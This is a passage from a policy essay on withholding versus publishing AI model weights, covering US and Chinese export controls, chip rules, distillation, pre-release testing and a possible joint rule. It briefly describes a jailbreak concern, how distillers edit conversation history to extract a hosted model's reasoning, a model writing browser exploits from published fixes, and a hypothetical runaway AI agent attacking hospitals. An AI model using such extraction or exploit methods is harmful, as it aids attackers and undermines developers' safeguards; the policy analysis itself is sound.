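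The mathematical model treats a substitute as either complete or absent, but Kimi K3 is only a partial substitute for the leading American models at hacking. Suppose a substitute provides 70% of the withheld model's value. Release then adds 0.39 after one year instead of 0.14, because even a state that has the substitute gains the missing 30%. The same substitute might be complete for summarising intercepted letters, so withholding a model can delay a state in hacking but not in surveillance.

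Finally, the formula leaves out an argument for withholding, because its rates don't change when a laboratory publishes. In practice, a rival developer that downloads the weights can study them and generate as many training answers as it likes without fake accounts, so it will probably match the laboratory's next model sooner.

Gomes (2026) describes the opposite effect in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled hardware and suppliers outside Western rules, so Chinese developers would gain customers and perhaps improve faster. But his evidence concerns other kinds of restriction. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Neither shows that withholding a model helped a rival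 state catch up.

### When there is no defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when publishing research makes its misuse more likely. Publication helps attackers less if they would get the knowledge anyway or couldn't apply it. It helps defenders only if a good defence exists and they can spread it easily. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Publishing the details of uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan build weapons to destroy each other's cities, without helping anyone defend against them.

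Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively placed much of AI on the unfavourable side, because AI often exploits habits that people can't easily give up. Criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Surveillance is an even clearer example, because the people being watched can't use the model to hide what they post. Release would help hardly any defenders, so it makes little sense to ask whether they wait longer than the police for a model. Commey's examples and those of Landolt and colleagues come from hacking, and their conclusions about defenders don't carry over to repression.

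Even in software, defenders have less of an advantage than they did in 2020. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox from fixes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. Such an attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a dangerous publication by saying that someone else would soon have published the same thing. Commey, by contrast, counts releases by competitors and foreign companies as substitutes for a withheld model. The right approach depends on whose releases the decision-maker can control. A government making a rule for all American developers shouldn't treat one American release as a substitute for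 another, since the rule would stop both. But it can't make rules for Zhipu, so it has to count GLM-5.3 as a substitute. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a joint rule, future Chinese releases would no longer count either.

### China and a state without laboratories

The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to apply it but not to produce it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". For model weights, the zone includes states that have engineers and some chips but can't train a comparable model. China is mostly above the zone, because its companies can train their own. A state with no suitable chips is below it, unless it rents computing power abroad or makes do with a small model. According to a count that Gomes cites, only 30 countries have public cloud data centres that offer AI chips.

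Suppose an American laboratory builds a model well ahead of everyone else's. Chinese companies need six months on average to match it and another three to publish their version, which is Iran's only other way to get a comparable model. After a year, publishing the American model would add 0.14 of the full uplift to China's capability and 0.25 to Iran's. If the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing, and Iran's remaining routes took three years on average, China's figure would stay at 0.14 and Iran's would rise to 0.72. If Iran needed more than a year to get the chips to run the American model, publication would add nothing to its capability in the first year.

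How long an American laboratory can delay Iran by withholding a model therefore depends largely on whether Beijing lets Chinese companies keep publishing theirs. While they do, withholding even a much better American model delays both Iran and China only by months. If they stopped, the delay could become long for Iran, but Iran is not about to overtake the United States in AI. China might, and withholding delays China least. Someone who wants to keep weights private because of Iran may have a good case, but it rests on the transfer claim and does not depend on democracies having an interest in leading.

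## What governments can control

A laboratory that withholds a model delays a foreign state only until someone else supplies a similar one. Governments can do more, because they can restrict access to chips and rented computers, and regulate every company on their territory. But they can't take back a model's weights once they are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". One is the supply of chips, because few companies make them and a state needs them to run even a free model.

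### Export controls on weights

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence to export sensitive items. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of items. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that added AI model weights to the list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. As Gomes points out, it left out published weights. It also left out closed models less capable than the best open one, since states could already download something better.

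The number of training operations is a crude measure of danger. A standard estimate of that number is six times the number of weights the model uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, several times as many tokens as developers usually report. The estimate ignores later training by trial and error, which also takes a lot of computation. Even so, a closed model as good as Kimi K3 could well have fallen below the threshold.

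Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it was dropping it. At that point BIS had only promised not to enforce the rule, though most accounts, including Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, call this a rescission. BIS formally removed entry 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

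If the rule had survived, an American developer would have needed a licence to keep the weights of its best models in a data centre in Riyadh. That would have given the US government a say over which governments could hold a copy. The rule wouldn't have stopped distillation or theft.

Stopping an American developer from publishing would be harder still. Export law doesn't cover software that is already public, so the government would have to require a licence before publication. American courts are very suspicious of such requirements because the First Amendment protects free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court struck down export licences for encryption source code because programmers use code to express ideas. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the licensing rules before the rehearing. The court's reasoning may not apply to model weights,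 since nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme anyway. In other areas of law, courts have taken such protections to include a quick decision and prompt review by a judge.

Just Security objects that export controls would require developers of open models to check who their users are, which would end open access without doing much about foreign misuse. The point about foreign misuse holds only while no American model is far ahead of open Chinese models.

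### Cutting off a hosted model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, both hosted models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the department feared a jailbreak, a trick that would get past the models' safeguards against hacking. *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality as requests came in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

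The legal basis was weak. The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied to people from every country.

Harvard Law Review also doubts that a hosted model's answer is an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review responds that the rules on showing technology to foreigners exempt compiled programs, even though engineers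 can, with much effort, turn those back into source code. The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation is apparently cheap enough for Chinese companies to do it on an industrial scale. But BIS has also written that a technology isn't released just because someone could potentially access it, which supports the critics.

A legal technology company sued on 23 June. The department lifted the order a week later, after what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) describes as a review of the national security concerns. Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. That may have contributed, but the new safeguards could equally explain the reversal, and the best open models were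 still some months behind. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the administration had by then extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the legal question is likely to come up again.

For 18 days, the order was more reliable than Anthropic's monitoring had ever been at blocking foreign spies who use American models through front companies. It also cut off banks in London and hospitals in Tokyo, but a hacking unit that had prepared for a cutoff could keep working with a downloaded model.

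Allied governments learned that Washington can switch off a service they depend on by sending a confidential letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three releases in the following days as responses to the order. Zhipu advertised GLM-5.2 as free of borders, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Models take longer than a few days to build, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of these releases. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think, but that model came out in 2025, long before the order. It is too early to tell how many governments have changed suppliers because of those 18 days, but any official who now proposes to run a ministry on an American hosted model will have to explain what happens if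 access is cut off.

They also conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of the technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the problem. The order exempted citizens and lawful residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other.

### Chips and rented computers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. For years, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. BIS closed much of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

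The rule avoids the legal problem with the June order because it applies to the chip and doesn't treat renting a computer as an export. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a seller can't avoid the requirement just by not asking. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule also covers chips whose use changes after delivery, and American chips inside foreign-made servers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

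"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s or 333 B200s. BIS combines the totals of data centres that are linked and work as one.

That is plenty for someone who only wants to run a model. By the rough estimate given earlier, 640 H200s, a number below the threshold, could process a million intercepted messages a day with Kimi K3. Separate American rules on military and intelligence users would still apply, but only if the data centre's owner knew whom it was serving.

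The threshold is a greater obstacle to developers. The main training run for South Korea's A.X K2, planned for 512 B200s over 70 days, would exceed it. A Chinese company could stay just below the threshold and do the same training in about 108 days, but it would have no capacity left for experiments or customers. Moonshot reportedly expects much slower releases if it loses all its overseas computing. It may keep some, because data centres can apply for licences and can still rent out smaller amounts.

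Smuggling also helps users more than developers. One network smuggled $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough to read eight million messages a day at the same rate. Leading developers use many times as many chips. A police force can also spread smuggled chips over several buildings, whereas a company training a large model normally needs thousands of them closely connected.

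The American controls are also inconsistent. Washington has approved limited sales of H200 chips to China. Beijing then discouraged its laboratories from buying them, in order to create demand for Chinese chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China isn't sprinting towards AGI, since a country that wanted the best models at any cost would take the better chip. Beijing could also be betting that Chinese chips will matter more in ten years than H200s do now. Domestic chips also suit the PLA because no foreign government can cut off the supply.

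Rules meant to stop smuggling also restrict buyers in some friendly countries. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that these requirements add to the restrictions for embargoed countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian university may therefore have to wait for a licence to buy chips that an American company in São Paulo can buy without one.

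Congress is considering further controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access directly instead of through its controls on the chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would make smuggling riskier by requiring exported chips to have a way to check their location. On 3 December 2026 lawmakers were still weighing stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

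Chip controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. Webster points out that a developer with too few chips can't easily train its next model and serve millions of customers at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own computers. Cheung and Wang likewise describe open weights as a way for China to offset its shortage of computing power. The controls could slow the development of Chinese models while giving developers a reason to keep releasing them to everyone, including Iran.

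### Measures against distillation

American developers' terms of service forbid competitors to distil their models, but those terms do little to stop a company that signs up under false names and answers only to Chinese courts. By October 2026 the US government had neither issued a comprehensive policy on distillation nor punished Chinese developers for it by adding them to the Entity List, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to anyone on that list.

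Listing a company may not achieve much. BIS put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Companies have had to do most of the work. Anthropic introduced new defences in October after industrial-scale campaigns against its Claude models. A program that uses a hosted model normally sends the whole conversation back with each request, so the program's owner can edit earlier parts to extract more of the model's reasoning. Anthropic now restricts such editing. It has also separated its models more strictly from one another, according to Zhou.

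If these defences work, they slow the Chinese developers first and then every government that waits for their published models. But they protect only the capabilities that American models have and open models lack, because anyone can distil an open model such as GLM-5.3 on their own computers without opening an account.

A government could help by making companies check their customers' identities and share information about suspicious accounts. Identity checks would also help expose spies who use hosted models, but they would burden honest customers in allied countries. Those customers have just seen how the US government can treat foreigners once it can identify them.

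### Tests before release

A testing requirement would bind developers before they release a model's weights, while a government can still control them. The three largest jurisdictions have taken different approaches to pre-release testing.

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models' hacking abilities before release, but disclaimed any power to license models. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in 2027. None of these measures lets an official block a release just because a model is dangerous. Amodei called for that power in a June essay, and Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the administration used a similar power against Anthropic days later.

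The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess the dangers, test the models against attack and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. By the estimate used above, Kimi K3 would pass that threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, so it probably qualifies. The Act's exemptions for open models don't cover models with systemic risk. In August 2026, EU officials gained the power to enforce these duties. They can order a Chinese developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but they can't retrieve copies already downloaded in countries such as Iran.

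In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the internet regulator before offering a service to the public. More than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser think this system refutes the idea that America can't regulate because China won't. It does show that a fast-moving industry can operate under official review. However, Chinese regulations are strongest on censorship and political monitoring, as Webster notes, and they did not stop Zhipu from publishing a model with weak safeguards against hacking.

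Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes bans on open models but argues that their developers should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. This seems reasonable, although the same test can be harder for an open model to pass.

The effect on foreign governments would depend on what the tests measure. A test for hacking could keep a state's hackers from getting a new American or European model for free. Models that can transcribe calls and sort dissidents' posts would still pass that test, and a test for surveillance would be hard to design because these tasks take only ordinary language skills.

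### Banning Chinese models at home

In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, some American officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Another idea was to make American companies liable for hosting the models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. By mid-October the government had not adopted a general ban and was relying on narrower measures, such as keeping Chinese models out of government purchases. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) proposed testing and standards alongside restrictions.

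A general ban would face several legal obstacles. The president's main power to impose sanctions comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. An amendment to that law protects the free exchange of "informational materials" with foreign countries. In 2020 two federal courts blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly on that ground. A court might decide that a file of weights is closer to a machine than to a book, but a company that downloads Qwen could at least argue that the amendment covers the weights.

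Congress could pass a new law that avoids the amendment, but the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. In January 2025 it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, relying on the government's concern that the app collected data on 170 million Americans. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that an American company runs on its own servers, because no data leaves them. The government would have a better case for restricting services hosted by Chinese companies, or for a ban limited to power stations and other sensitive places.

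None of this would stop a foreign army from using the models. A PLA unit or a ministry in Moscow can get Qwen from a Chinese website whether or not Airbnb is allowed to use it. American customers bring the developers of Chinese open models little money, since many pay nothing, so losing them would hardly slow the next release.

Liability for hosting is a partial exception. In 2025, Russian hackers targeted Ukrainian officials with a program that relied on Qwen, a model hosted by the American company Hugging Face. If liability had made Hugging Face stop hosting Qwen, the program would have failed, but the hackers could have run the same model on a server elsewhere, probably within days.

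### Beijing's choice

The Chinese government mostly determines which open-weight models Iran and Russia can download. In a speech on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness", which some listeners took as a promise. Webster is more cautious, because the phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models, and because Xi ended the speech by calling for better safeguards against losing control of AI.

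About a week and a half before the speech, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on overseas access to their best models. Nusca (2026) reports in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* that the talks included unreleased models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing had watched Washington control who could use Mythos and wanted a similar power.

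On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit some exports and restrict others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, or of AI agents that serve national defence. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) adds that models trained on merely "important data" would be restricted whatever their size. The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

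The exceptions are large. Technology already public is exempt, including the downloaded copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Open-source exports would get simplified licences, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants more oversight when a company transfers the technology itself or installs it on foreign servers.

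China's approach would be almost the reverse of the American one. The US government restricted a hosted service in a June order, but its export law exempts published weights. The Chinese government would oversee the release of weights and leave hosted services alone.

Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared, and public comments closed on 15 November. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Their early approval suggests that Beijing still allows open releases, but if publishing requires such a right, Beijing can refuse it to the next company. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October essay by Vivek Chilukuri, describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open models. China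 Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that the controls could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies.

The effect of the clauses on malicious code and software flaws depends largely on how officials interpret them. Almost any model that is very good at programming can find software flaws, and GLM-5.3 can write working attacks. If the clauses cover general-purpose models, Zhipu might need permission to publish a stronger successor, and might not get it. If they cover only specialised hacking tools, little would change.

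Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop open releases. Chinese people have to prove their identity to get online, the authorities watch the large platforms, and running the best models at full capacity can require equipment worth millions of dollars. He finds it more plausible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests will lead Beijing to stop. The first serious attack on a Chinese bank carried out with a Chinese open model might therefore do more to change the policy than any American law.

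If Beijing stopped the publication of model weights, Iran and Russia would have to use a Chinese hosted service or ask for a licence to get newer models. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to want to send its intercepted messages to servers in another country, even a friendly one. But Beijing could still grant licences to governments it liked. Publication currently gives Moscow, Kyiv and Taipei the same model, whereas licensing would let China help Moscow alone.

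### What Washington and Beijing could do together

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The incident channel doesn't limit what anyone builds or publishes, but it could help if, for example, criminals in China used a runaway AI agent against American hospitals and Washington suspected the Chinese military.

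The United States and China could achieve more with a joint rule on publishing model weights than either could alone. They could agree that companies must test models for hacking and biological risks, and must not publish the weights of any model above a certain level of risk. American and Chinese developers make nearly all the strongest models, so Iran, North Korea and private criminals would have few other sources. France and South Korea also have capable developers and would have to join eventually.

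Such an agreement would be unusually easy to check, because everyone can see when a company publishes a model. A government could still secretly give weights to an ally, or let them leak and deny responsibility.

It would not stop the PLA or the Pentagon from using unpublished models, which is probably why both governments could accept it. For the same reason, it would not satisfy people whose main fear is Chinese military power. Smaller democracies might like it even less. If the best models were available only as services from two countries, a hospital in Nairobi would depend on governments that had shown in June and October 2026 how readily they would restrict access.

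As of early December 2026, the instruments stand as follows.

| Instrument | Legal basis and status | Route it closes | Effect on a state user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control of closed weights | January 2025 rule, never enforced and formally removed in November 2026 | Legal transfer of unpublished weights | None on states that download published models |
| Export control of hosted access | Letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026, lifted on 30 June | Hosted access, including through front companies | Blocks spies and allies alike, and both can switch to downloaded models |
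| Controls on chips and rented computers | Export rules since 2022, extended on 19 November 2026, with stricter ones before Congress | Much of Chinese development, and running models on a very large scale | Delays future models but hardly limits the use of existing ones |
| Measures against distillation | Companies' contracts and technical defences, with no comprehensive federal policy as of October 2026 | Distillation from hosted models | Slows Chinese developers and the states that wait for their releases |
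| Tests before release | Binding in the EU, voluntary at federal level in the US, required in China for public services | Publication of models that fail, if officials can block it | Could deny states new hacking tools, but not surveillance tools |
| Domestic ban on Chinese models | Officials floated it in July 2026, but the government had adopted no general ban by mid-October | None, except hosting by American companies | Almost none |
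| Chinese limits on publication | Draft of 16 October 2026, with registration already required | Chinese releases, for future models only | None on the PLA, potentially large on Iran and Russia |
| Agreement between the US and China | Dialogue and incident channel since September 2026, with no limits on models | None yet, though a joint rule could close publication in both countries | None yet, potentially large on states without leading developers |
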